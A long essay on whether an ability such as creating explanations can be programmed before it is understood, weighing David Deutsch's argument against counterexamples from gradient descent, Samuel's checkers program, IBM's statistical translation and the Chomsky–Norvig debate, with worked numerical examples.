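# Can We Program an Ability We Do Not Understand? The Argument from Explanatory Knowledge and the Reply from Language, Proof and Manipulation

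## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

According to the understanding-first argument, no programmer can yet build a machine that creates explanations, because nobody yet understands how people create them. Its defenders mostly take it from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation who also writes on the philosophy of knowledge. Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of why or how something is so. Someone who knows that the Earth turns on its axis knows why the sun rises, which they could not learn from a list of past sunrise times or a formula for predicting tomorrow's. Deutsch reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a program that can create explanations as people do. He defines a person as a "universal explainer", a being that can create and understand any explanation.

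One of his followers summarizes the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. Until we understand how humans create explanatory knowledge, the writer says, "we cannot program that capacity". The writer uses this claim to argue against the fear of runaway superintelligence. If AGI requires a breakthrough in philosophy, then making present systems larger will not produce it, and it will not take anyone by surprise. *Worldview iPeople*, another post on the forum, argues similarly that programmers cannot yet create a genuine AGI because so little is known about thinking.

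The shortest version of the usual reply is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superhuman AI built with present techniques would kill everyone. The page, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, makes two points. The first is that recent progress in AI came from gradient descent, an automatic procedure for adjusting a program's numbers, which people can run without understanding intelligence. The second is that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. The page is unsigned, although Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in the first person elsewhere on the site. In its fuller form, the reply from existing systems is that machines already use language, prove theorems and handle objects, although nobody has a complete account of how people do any of these things.

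### Premises and conclusion

Set out in steps, the understanding-first argument is this:

1. Nobody can program an ability before understanding it.
2. Nobody understands how people create explanations.
3. So nobody can yet program the ability to create explanations.

The conclusion follows, provided "understand" means the same thing in both premises. Both sides accept premise 2. In an abridged essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch wrote that "no brain on Earth is yet close to knowing what brains do" to achieve their unique feats. His opponents' *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also on the book's website, acknowledges that science knows very little about many of the algorithms the brain uses, though its authors expect later scientists to work them out.

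The dispute is about premise 1. That premise is a universal claim, so a single counterexample, an ability that some machine has and that its builders did not understand, is enough to refute it. A counterexample would leave the conclusion without support but would not show that it is false, because even if some abilities need no prior understanding, the creation of explanations may not be one of them. Somebody could accept every proposed counterexample and still hold, for other reasons, that machines will not create explanations for a century.

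The website's two counterexamples, trained machines and natural selection, also fall short in different ways. Trained machines are programs that people made, so premise 1 applies to them, but the abilities they display may not include the one in dispute. Natural selection did produce creatures that create explanations, but nobody programmed them, so a strict reader of premise 1 can set the case aside. Commenters in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, had the same exchange. One offered human evolution as an example of success, and another answered that historical evolution is not quite the same as the evolutionary algorithms that programmers write. The strict reading is fair, but evolution still shows that no law of nature requires someone to understand the ability before it can arise. The defender is left with a claim about what human programmers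 can achieve in a reasonable time, without the planet and billions of years that evolution had.

Deutsch's well-known maxim, "If you can't program it, you haven't understood it", is the converse of premise 1, though it can be mistaken for it. *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024), a page of quotations from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, takes its title from the maxim. The maxim means that anyone who understands something can program it, whereas premise 1 is the claim that anyone who can program something understands it. A person can consistently accept the maxim and reject premise 1, just as one can believe that every good cook can make an omelette but deny that everyone who makes omelettes is a good cook. Deutsch's remark in the same book that once philosophers have solved the problem of creativity, "programming it will not be difficult", also concerns the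 step from understanding to programming. Neither the maxim nor the remark supports premise 1, which therefore needs a separate defence.

### Four things "understand" may mean

Much of the dispute turns on the word "understand", which has at least four senses that matter here.

Understanding an ability may mean knowing the steps by which people exercise it. This is the natural reading of premise 2. On this reading, premise 1 is doubtful even without considering modern AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, played superb chess, but its engineers could not work out how Kasparov chose his moves from what they knew about the program.

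Those engineers did know how the finished machine works. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the book's website, they could have given the full meaning of every number in the program. Builders of today's trained systems cannot do this. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Their makers set the conditions but cannot say precisely why the result picks one word over another. Knowing the arithmetic does not explain the choice either. The same page compares this to explaining a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, by describing quantum fields. The description would be true but useless to someone who wants to know how the gears work.

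A builder may also know a method that produces the machine, as gardeners know how to grow tomatoes. Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard, makes this comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025): you plant the seed, you water and weed, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Many quarrels arise because people confuse knowing the method with understanding the machine. According to *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another of the website's pages, engineers who hear that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI take it to mean that nobody knows how to grow one, and they are indignant because they do know how.

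Last, a person may be able to recognise success without being able to produce it, as a diner can tell good soup from bad. Deutsch allows something like this for AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains how it chose the problem and reached the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find that convincing. He can accept the test without knowing how a person or a machine would pass it.

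No single sense of "understand" makes premise 1 safe and also leaves premise 2 as something the other side already accepts. If it means knowing the human mechanism, premise 2 is true, but every counterexample to premise 1 applies. If it means knowing how the finished machine works, trained systems refute premise 1 again, since their builders had them running before anyone could explain their insides. If it means knowing a method for building the machine, premise 1 looks close to a truism, but premise 2 becomes the claim that nobody has a method that would yield a creator of explanations, which is what the two sides disagree about. Even in this sense premise 1 is open to doubt, because people can run a method without knowing in advance which abilities it will produce, and find out afterwards that it was the right one. If it means being able to recognise success, premise 1 becomes quite plausible,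 at least for machines that learn, but premise 2 becomes doubtful, because people do tell good explanations from bad ones, though not always and not by a rule they could write down.

### What a defender can answer

A defender of the understanding-first argument has three ways out, and can combine them.

One option is to restrict premise 1. Perhaps programmers can program chess or translation without understanding them, but creating explanations is a special case. Deutsch points in this direction in his essay for the Oxford Martin School, where he calls the functionality of an AGI "qualitatively different from that of any other kind of computer program". Counterexamples from language, proof and manipulation don't refute the restricted premise. But it lacks the common-sense appeal of "you can't program what you don't understand", and a claim about a single ability seems to need its own argument.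 Deutsch does have one, which rests on his view that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses.

Another way to defend premise 1 is to deny that the machines have the abilities. On this view a language model is not a counterexample because it only recombines text that people wrote, which is not using language. But if "really using language" means using it by the mechanism people use, then no machine could count as a counterexample until someone had copied that mechanism, and premise 1 would be true whatever anybody built. The denial therefore needs a test of the ability that does not mention how the ability comes about. We can check whether a proof is valid regardless of who found it, and whether a robot has put the cup on the shelf. It is much harder to agree on what would count as using language.

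The remaining answer is that the builders did understand after all, in some sense that the critics have overlooked. They knew how to train the system, or they knew what a good result would look like. This answer plainly has some merit. But anyone who gives it must use the same sense of "understand" in premise 2, and then show that people lack that kind of understanding where explanations are concerned.

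### Writing a program and training one

How much a builder must understand depends on whether they write the program or train it. Temperature conversion shows the difference in a simple case. In the 2012 essay that the LessWrong commenters quote, Deutsch used it as an example of a program whose acceptable outputs one could list beforehand.

A programmer who knows the rule for turning degrees Celsius into degrees Fahrenheit can write it down:

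F = 1.8C + 32

The machine follows the rule, and the programmer already had all the knowledge the program contains. Premise 1 seems obvious for this kind of programming.

Now suppose that the programmer doesn't know the rule but has read a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer side by side. To keep the numbers small, c is the temperature in tens of degrees Celsius. The readings are (0, 32), (1, 50) and (2, 68), where (1, 50) means that 10 °C corresponds to 50 °F. The programmer guesses that a straight line will fit the readings and writes the prediction as wc + b, where w and b are still to be found and both start at zero.

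Training, the automatic adjustment of a program's numbers so that its outputs score better, needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are. That measure is the loss. Here it is the mean squared error: take the difference between each prediction and the true reading, square it, and average the squares. With w = b = 0 the program predicts 0 every time, so the loss is

(32² + 50² + 68²) / 3 = 2,716

Gradient descent asks how the loss would change if each number moved a little. The answer is a pair of slopes, called the gradient:

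slope for w = (2/3) × [0 × (−32) + 1 × (−50) + 2 × (−68)] = −124

slope for b = (2/3) × [(−32) + (−50) + (−68)] = −100

Both slopes are negative, so raising either number would lower the loss. The procedure moves each number against its slope, by 0.1 times the slope's size, which gives w = 12.4 and b = 10. The three predictions are now 10, 22.4 and 34.8, which are still too low, but the loss has fallen to about 783. A second step gives w ≈ 18.7 and b ≈ 15.5, with a loss of about 250. For a while w overshoots, reaching nearly 24 because b is still too small, then falls as b rises. After a hundred steps w is about 18.03 and b about 31.96, and further steps bring them as close as one likes to 18 and 32. Since c counts tens of degrees, a w of 18 matches the 1.8 per degree in the written rule.

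Nobody put 1.8 or 32 into the program, so in one sense the programmer has obtained a rule without knowing it beforehand. But the programmer still had to supply the form of the rule (a straight line), the examples, and the measure of error. Because the true relation is a straight line, the trained program will also be right at 90 °C, even though it had no example at that temperature. If the programmer had chosen the wrong form, more training would not have fixed that.

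Both programs also lack what the dispute calls explanatory knowledge. They contain a rule that predicts Fahrenheit readings but not the reason for the 1.8 in it, which is that water's freezing and boiling points are 100 degrees apart on the Celsius scale and 180 on the Fahrenheit scale.

### Larger systems and their judges

A large language model is also a formula with adjustable numbers, but it often has billions of them in place of w and b. The formula is a neural network, which arranges the numbers in layers. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. The examples take little human labour to prepare, because the right answer is whatever comes next in the text. Developers usually then train the model further with feedback and reward.

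Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, without showing it the right answer. In a reinforcement learning version of the temperature task, the program would not be given the correct readings of 32, 50 and 68. It would guess a reading and receive only a score, with closer guesses scoring higher, and training would make high-scoring guesses more likely.

All these procedures need a judge, which is whatever a search or training process uses to determine that one attempt is better than another. In the temperature example, the judge is the mean squared error. It can also be a person who picks the better of two answers, or a proof checker such as Lean, which is a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. A judge is a piece of the fourth kind of understanding, the ability to recognise success, in a form the process can use.

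Commenters in the LessWrong discussion had already disagreed about whether anyone could supply a judge for explanations. One proposed a program that generates random hypotheses about dark matter, works out their consequences and checks them against the data. The commenter admitted that the program would be slow, but considered this only a problem of efficiency. Another replied that such a search needs a way to tell, at every step, which candidates are more likely to succeed, and compared the proposal to a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. Deutsch's own objection, which the commenters quote, concerns the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. He argues that the test's judges "need to have the target ability themselves", so nobody could automate them without already having an AGI.

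Agreement with the data is not enough to judge a hypothesis by. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* gives the example "My neighbor is a witch; she did it!", which could account for almost anything and is a bad explanation partly for that reason. It holds that computer science and probability theory have already solved the problem of choosing between hypotheses. It mentions Minimum Message Length, which favours the hypothesis that allows the shortest combined description of itself and the data, and the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can express. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, though programmers can approximate it. A more basic objection, which a follower of Deutsch could make, is that both standards reward a hypothesis for being short and fitting the data, even if it explains nothing. The line with w = 18 and b = 32 is short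 and fits the data perfectly, but it does not explain why the data follow that line.

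## 1950 to 2011: from written rules to learning from examples

### Lovelace's objection and the child machine

The idea behind premise 1, that a machine can do only what somebody already understands, is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing (1950) called this Lady Lovelace's objection and gave two answers.

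One answer is that machines surprise their programmers. Turing admitted that his own surprises often came from hasty calculation, but he thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. Someone can know every rule of chess and still not know the best reply to a given move. So a machine can work out something its programmer didn't know, even when the programmer wrote every instruction. This only slightly weakens premise 1, because the programmer still understands the method.

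In the other answer, Turing went further and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that a program able to do well in the test would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years, and he wanted something quicker. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would need to write only the mechanism and teaching could supply the rest.

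They would not have to understand children to get the mechanism right, either. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and keep the better version. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in the place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will cure it. On this picture, the search needs someone to judge which version is better, but it can start without understanding, which speeds it up.

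Turing also saw that teaching by reward and punishment alone, as in reinforcement learning, would be slow, because each signal carries very little information. He wrote that a child who had to learn a poem by guessing its text, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". So he also wanted to teach through other channels, such as orders in a symbolic language.

He then concluded, and this matters for premise 1, that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone using a computer for ordinary calculation tries to have a clear picture of its state at every moment. This ignorance is strictly compatible with Lovelace's remark, since people may know how to order a machine to learn, but it rules out reading the remark to mean that they must know what the machine will have learned.

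In 1950 this was only a proposal. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had experimented with one child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

### Abilities with no short description

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first stored-program computers, had already suggested in a 1948 lecture why a builder might have to do without a description of the ability. The lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, starts from a result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They had shown that a network of simplified nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. This is close to Deutsch's maxim that anyone who understands a thing can program it.

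Von Neumann questioned whether anyone could give such a description, using the example of seeing that something is a triangle. It is easy to say how to recognise a triangle with straight, complete sides. One can then add triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the sides, or with only shading and no outline, but the list gets longer and vaguer. Triangles are also a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. He thought the wiring of the visual brain might be the simplest description of that ability available, and that any attempt to put it into words might be longer and less manageable than the wiring.

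If von Neumann was right about some ability, programmers who had to understand it first would be waiting for a short account that does not exist. They could still copy the mechanism, or find a process that produces one. But he offered the idea only as a possibility, and elsewhere in the lecture he made a claim that a defender of the understanding-first argument might quote. He said it was unlikely that anyone could build much more complex machines without "a very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information", and inconceivable that anyone could build one as complex as the human nervous system without it. He meant a general theory, about such things as how a long chain of operations survives the failure of single parts. Engineers could have much of that theory and still lack an account of how people see or speak.

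### Writing the skill down

Turing had suggested two ways to begin: start with an abstract activity such as chess, or give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English. Over the next two decades researchers attempted both logic and English, but they mostly wrote rules for these skills instead of teaching them to machines.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by replacing one expression with another. For example, *Principia* has the axiom "if p or p, then p". Replacing p with "not-p" gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". Since *Principia*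 defines "A implies B" as "not-A or B", the program could rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p". This proved the theorem "if p implies not-p, then not-p".

When no replacement worked, the program looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the target, and tried to prove A. Or, to prove "A implies C", it found a known "A implies B" and tried to prove "B implies C". It used rules of thumb about which expressions looked alike to avoid trying everything. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than its inventors had expected.

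The Logic Theorist's three builders had a complete account of what makes a step valid, because logicians had already written one. But they had only rules of thumb for choosing among the valid steps. Turing had observed that such choices separate "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not a sound and a fallacious one. Still, the builders wrote those rules of thumb themselves and could follow every move, so the Logic Theorist is a poor counterexample to premise 1. It does support Turing's first answer to Lovelace, since nobody had given it the proof of theorem 2.85.

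The best-known program that used written rules to understand English was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970. It conversed about toy blocks on a simulated table and moved them with a simulated hand. Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes how it combined a full syntactic analysis of each sentence with information about the conversation and the world. The sentence "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" shows why it needed both. Grammar alone allows the sentence to mean either that the pyramid already on the block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto the block already in the box. SHRDLU could check the table, find that no blue pyramid was on a block, and rule out the first reading.

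The method worked because Winograd had written down everything there was to know about that table, which nobody could do for a kitchen. Within a few years he had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a system based on different principles. His *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) concentrated on open problems in the field.

Machine translation ran into the same trouble earlier and with more money at stake. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated Russian-to-English translation with 250 words and six rules of grammar, and some of those involved expected the general problem to be solved within a few years. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel countered with the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader takes the pen to be a child's playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen, but no grammar or dictionary contains that fact. One could add it, but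 there was no end in sight to the other such facts a program would need. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, reported so unfavourably on machine translation that most of the funding stopped.

Companies still continued to build and sell rule-based translators. Church (1991) named Systran among several commercial systems priced under $100,000 and thought they were beginning to find real uses. But Sharman (1990), in *An Introduction to Statistical Machine Translation*, judged that none of the many techniques tried so far had "proved outstandingly successful".

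### Why the rules ran out

Turing had already agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. A rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one does not cover a fault that makes both light up together. A driver may decide that it is safest to stop, but that decision may lead to a further difficulty that no rule covers yet.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason why experts could not simply supply the missing rules. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* in 1966. People can recognize a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. He had earlier used the example of cyclists, who keep their balance by steering into each fall. How sharply they must turn depends on their speed and angle of lean. Physicists can write this relation down, but most cyclists have never heard of it,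 and knowing it would not help a beginner.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and then at Berkeley, used this to attack the AI of the day. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules, even unconscious ones. They see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, purposes and long experience. So programmers who question experts and write down their answers get rules for beginners.

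In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people do these things so well that they don't notice any difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and deliberately, which makes the steps easier to report.

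All of this supports premise 1 for programs that people write, because nobody can type in rules that nobody can state. Turing had already answered the stronger conclusion, which some drew, that no machine can have an ability whose rules cannot be stated. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which apply to a person's body whether or not anyone knows them. A lack of rules of conduct is no evidence of a lack of laws of behaviour. He had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers from the replies they had seen. The program was entirely mechanical, but an observer could not work out its rule from its replies.

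So programmers needed a way to get the laws into a machine without stating them, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had already described a small example in 1959, his checkers program. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, a list of 38 features that might matter, and the general aim of coming out ahead in pieces, but not the weights. The program adjusted those itself while playing repeatedly against another copy of itself. It compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, then changed the weights to reduce the difference. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, it could play better than he could.

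So Samuel had written a program that played better than he could, but he had still supplied the features. He wrote that the program should ideally invent them itself, but that nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so.

### Counting words at IBM

IBM took up speech recognition in 1972. According to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the company worried that its customers might one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech looked likely to use up a lot of it. Frederick Jelinek, who soon took over the group, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. He and his colleagues treated speech as such a channel. A string of words W goes in and a sound A comes out, and the recogniser has to find the W that makes P(W) × P(A|W) as large as possible. P(W) is the probability that anyone would say those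 words, and P(A|W) is the probability that speaking them would produce that sound.

They then had to estimate P(W) for ordinary English. Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, told the others not to worry, saying "I will just make a little grammar". He never did, and the phrase became a standing joke. Instead, the group estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large body of text. Any new text contains trigrams that never occurred in the old one. A plain count would give these a probability of zero, so the recogniser would be bound to get them wrong. The group therefore blended the trigram frequencies with those of word pairs and single words.

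Meanwhile a six-year American government programme was funding several other teams to build speech recognisers, most of which used templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek thought the best was Dragon, which two graduate students, Jim and Janet Baker, had built on a statistical model. He was not a neutral judge, and IBM had not competed.

Jelinek recalled that his group was "sure" a grammatical model would beat their crude counts. They tried using the parts of speech of the preceding words, but this did not help. In 1987 they commissioned a large collection of English sentences with the structure of each marked by hand, and they preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists for the work. The work relied on people's ability to see how a sentence divides up, which most fluent speakers have but few can explain.

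For translation the group used the same formula. In the notation of Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, the program receives a French sentence f and chooses the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) × P(f|e)

This follows from Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of e given f is P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f). The French sentence f is the same for every candidate e, so P(f) does not affect the choice. P(e), the language model, measures how likely e is as an English sentence. P(f|e), the translation model, measures how likely a translator is to produce f from e.

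For example, the French sentence "J'ai faim" could be translated as "I have hunger" or "I am hungry". The probabilities here are invented and far larger than real ones. "I have hunger" matches the French word for word, so P(f|e) might be 0.5, but English speakers hardly ever say it, so P(e) might be 0.0001. "I am hungry" is a looser match, with a P(f|e) of 0.1, but it is much more common, with a P(e) of 0.002.

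I am hungry: 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002

I have hunger: 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005

The idiomatic sentence wins by a factor of four. No one has had to write a rule about how the French talk of hunger.

*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) took its probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both English and French. The researchers extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences. Their translation model used three kinds of probability: that a given English word produces a given French word, that it produces none, one or several French words, and that a word in one position ends up in another. The pairs don't show which word produced which, so the program had to work this out by repeated guessing.

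Two tiny pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur", show how this works if we consider only the first sort of probability. At the start, every English word is equally likely to produce any French word, so within each pair "the" and the noun each get half the credit for each French word. Over both pairs, "the" gets a whole credit for "la" but only half a credit each for "maison" and "fleur". Its probability of producing "la" is therefore 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the others, while "house" is still equally likely to produce "la" or "maison". In the next round, the program divides the credit for "maison" in proportion to these new probabilities, 1/4 for "the" and 1/2 for "house", so "house" gets two thirds of it. The probability that "house" produces "maison" rises to 4/7, and the probability that "the" produces "la" rises to 3/5. Further rounds push both towards 1.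 Throughout, the model is judged by the probability it gives to the sentence pairs people actually wrote.

In one experiment Brown and colleagues estimated some 81 million such numbers from 40,000 sentence pairs. The program correctly found that "not" usually produces two French words, typically "ne" and "pas". It also found that "hear" produces "bravo" with a probability of 0.992. In the Canadian parliament, English speakers shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!", so in the model one "hear" produces "bravo" and the other produces nothing. No linguist would have written that rule, which would be wrong nearly everywhere outside that parliament.

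The 1990 system contained almost no grammar. Brown and colleagues said that it treated words as "unanalyzed wholes", with no connection between "tall" and "taller", and the sentence as a "structureless sequence". Yet counting alone captured a surprising amount of English word order. When they jumbled the words of 38 short sentences and had a trigram model put them back in order, it restored 24 exactly and kept the meaning of 8 more. Translation was harder. With a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the system translated 73 new French sentences, and the group rated 35 of the translations (48 per cent) as reasonable. That was generous, because 13 of those 35 differed in meaning from the official translation. Another 27 of the 73 were ungrammatical.

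By 1993 the system, now called Candide, was good enough to compare with Systran, which some considered the best commercial translator in the world. In tests run for the American government, human scorers rated translations from 0 to 1 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original's content came through. Candide wrote slightly more fluent English than Systran (0.580 against 0.540) but lost more of the content (0.670 against 0.743 for adequacy). Unaided human translators scored above 0.8 on both measures.

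Candide also still used written rules at that point. Berger and colleagues describe steps that reduced French verbs to their infinitives and reshaped English phrases to look more like French ones, so that "my aunt's pen" became something like "pen's my aunt". They listed better grammatical analysis among the most promising ways forward. A defender of premise 1 can fairly point out that knowledge of language still helped, and that professional translators had supplied the examples. But those translators supplied finished sentences without explaining how they arrived at them, and IBM's theory was about channels and probabilities. Nobody in the group had to know how people translate. Candide matched its rivals but not people, so it counts against premise 1 only for a rather modest version of the ability.

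### Chomsky and Norvig

By 2011 statistical methods dominated computer work on language, and the disagreement over them became public at a conference for MIT's 150th anniversary. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked about the methods' success. The influential linguist Noam Chomsky replied that there had been some successes and a lot of failures, and that the field was using a notion of success he thought was new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". In a lecture the year before, he had used physics as his standard of comparison. *Straw men and Bee Science*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, transcribes a passage from that lecture.

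Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that engineering success is not the measure of science but held that it is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before switching to statistical methods, and he had seen nobody switch in the other direction.

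Part of their quarrel was about what word statistics can do. In 1957 Chomsky had shown that a model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words can't handle all of English. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles", the verb has to agree with "she", and a speaker can always add enough "evers" to put "she" beyond the model's range. Norvig accepted the proof but said that it applies to chains of words, not to probabilistic models in general. He had a stronger reply to Chomsky's other famous example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse. Chomsky had said that no English speaker had met either string before, although only the first is grammatical. Norvig trained a crude word model on books printed before 1955, and it gave the first string about 10,000 times the probability of the second.

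Chomsky's main complaint still stands. As Norvig summarised it, statistical models simulate language in completely the wrong way, because people don't choose the third word of a sentence by looking up the first two in a table. This complaint is useful in the dispute over premise 1, because anyone who objects that engineers are getting results without understanding how people use language grants that they are getting results. Chomsky could still say that the results were poor, and in 2011 he had a case, but that objection gets weaker as the machines improve.

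His complaint is more useful to someone who thinks that explanation is a special case. Norvig himself gave a good example. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. To find the number of handshakes, one can reason that each of n justices shakes n − 1 hands and that this counts every handshake twice, so the answer is n(n − 1)/2. Or one can look it up in a table of the answers for zero to nine justices. Norvig called these the same theory because they agree in every case that can arise, but he allowed that the reasoning is more useful if Congress adds a justice. The formula gives 45 handshakes for ten justices, while the table stops at 36 for nine. IBM's program was better than a table in this respect, because it translated sentences that were in none of its examples. But like the table, it did not explain why an answer was right.

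## 2011 to 2019: David Deutsch's case that creativity must be understood first

In the same year that Chomsky complained about statistical models, Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, put explanation at the centre of a general theory of knowledge. He begins with the night sky. Stars look like bright dots to the naked eye, but astronomers say they are enormous balls of hot gas that shine because they turn hydrogen into helium, although nobody has been inside one to look. Deutsch asks how people get from seeing dots to knowing what stars are, and he thinks AI researchers have failed because they answer that question wrongly.

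He applied this to AI in one chapter of the book and in two essays: "Creative Blocks" (2012), in the magazine Aeon, and "Beyond Reward and Punishment" (2019), in a collection about AI.

### Why the program must exist

Deutsch has no doubt that a machine could create explanations. In the version of the Aeon essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues from the universality of computation, which means that a program on a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, could imitate anything physical objects do in any desired detail. Brains are physical objects, so there is a program that does what a brain does when it thinks up an explanation, and the difficulty is finding it.

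This gives premise 1 at least one exception, unless copying a brain doesn't count as programming. If engineers could record a human brain in enough detail to simulate it, the simulation would create explanations as the original did, even if the engineers had no idea how. They would be copying the mechanism, as von Neumann had suggested. Nobody can yet do this with a human brain, but anyone who accepts universality has to allow that it is possible in principle.

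In the book, Deutsch rejects some researchers' view that nobody had found the program because computers were too slow. He says Turing had expected about a billion binary digits of memory to be enough, on a machine no faster than those of 1950. Deutsch's own laptop had over a thousand times that memory and about a million times the speed. He also argues that if speed were the only obstacle, somebody could have written a program that passes the Turing test but takes a year over each reply. No such program exists, although he says people would gladly wait for it.

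That answer works against anyone who thinks programmers already know what to write, but it is weak when applied to training, because finding a program by training can take far more computing than running it. A computer that does ten billion steps a second would need about 300,000 years to complete a search of 10²³ steps, even if the resulting program could reply instantly. Someone who had the right training method in 2011 but only a laptop to run it on would therefore not have found the program.

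Deutsch concluded instead that the field was missing an idea. He wrote in 2012 that it had made no progress in six decades, that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been, and that the whole problem was "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology".

### Conjecture, criticism and "hard to vary"

He means Karl Popper's philosophy. According to Popper, people form theories by guessing (conjecture) and then looking for mistakes in their guesses (criticism), not by deriving them from observations. Observation mostly helps with criticism. In 1920, for example, the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that the sun might get its energy by turning hydrogen into helium, long before physicists could say which reactions were involved. He could not have derived this idea from observing sunlight.

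The view that Deutsch rejects is inductivism, which holds that theories come from repeated experience, on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. He recalls seeing thousands of dates in years that began with 19. Then one day the year began with 20, and he wasn't surprised. A crude inductive rule would have been. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, says that after n occurrences without an exception, the probability of another is

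(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For someone who had seen 10,000 such dates by 31 December 1999, this comes to 10,001/10,002, so the rule gives a probability of about 99.99 per cent that the next day's year would also begin with 19. Everybody knew it would begin with 20 because they knew how calendars work.

Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of the essay thought this was unfair to statistics. One objected that Deutsch assumes a naive method and a tiny set of data, whereas people learn about dates alongside a huge amount of other experience. Another said that a program that had seen every year from 1900 to 1999 could learn that 0 follows 9 and that the digit to the left then goes up by one, and so predict 2000. That commenter admitted that the program might also infer that the century never changes, and predict 1900. I think the admission matters more than the reply, because both rules fit all hundred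 years, so those years alone can't show which is right. A longer record would rule out this mistake, but other wrong rules would fit that record too.

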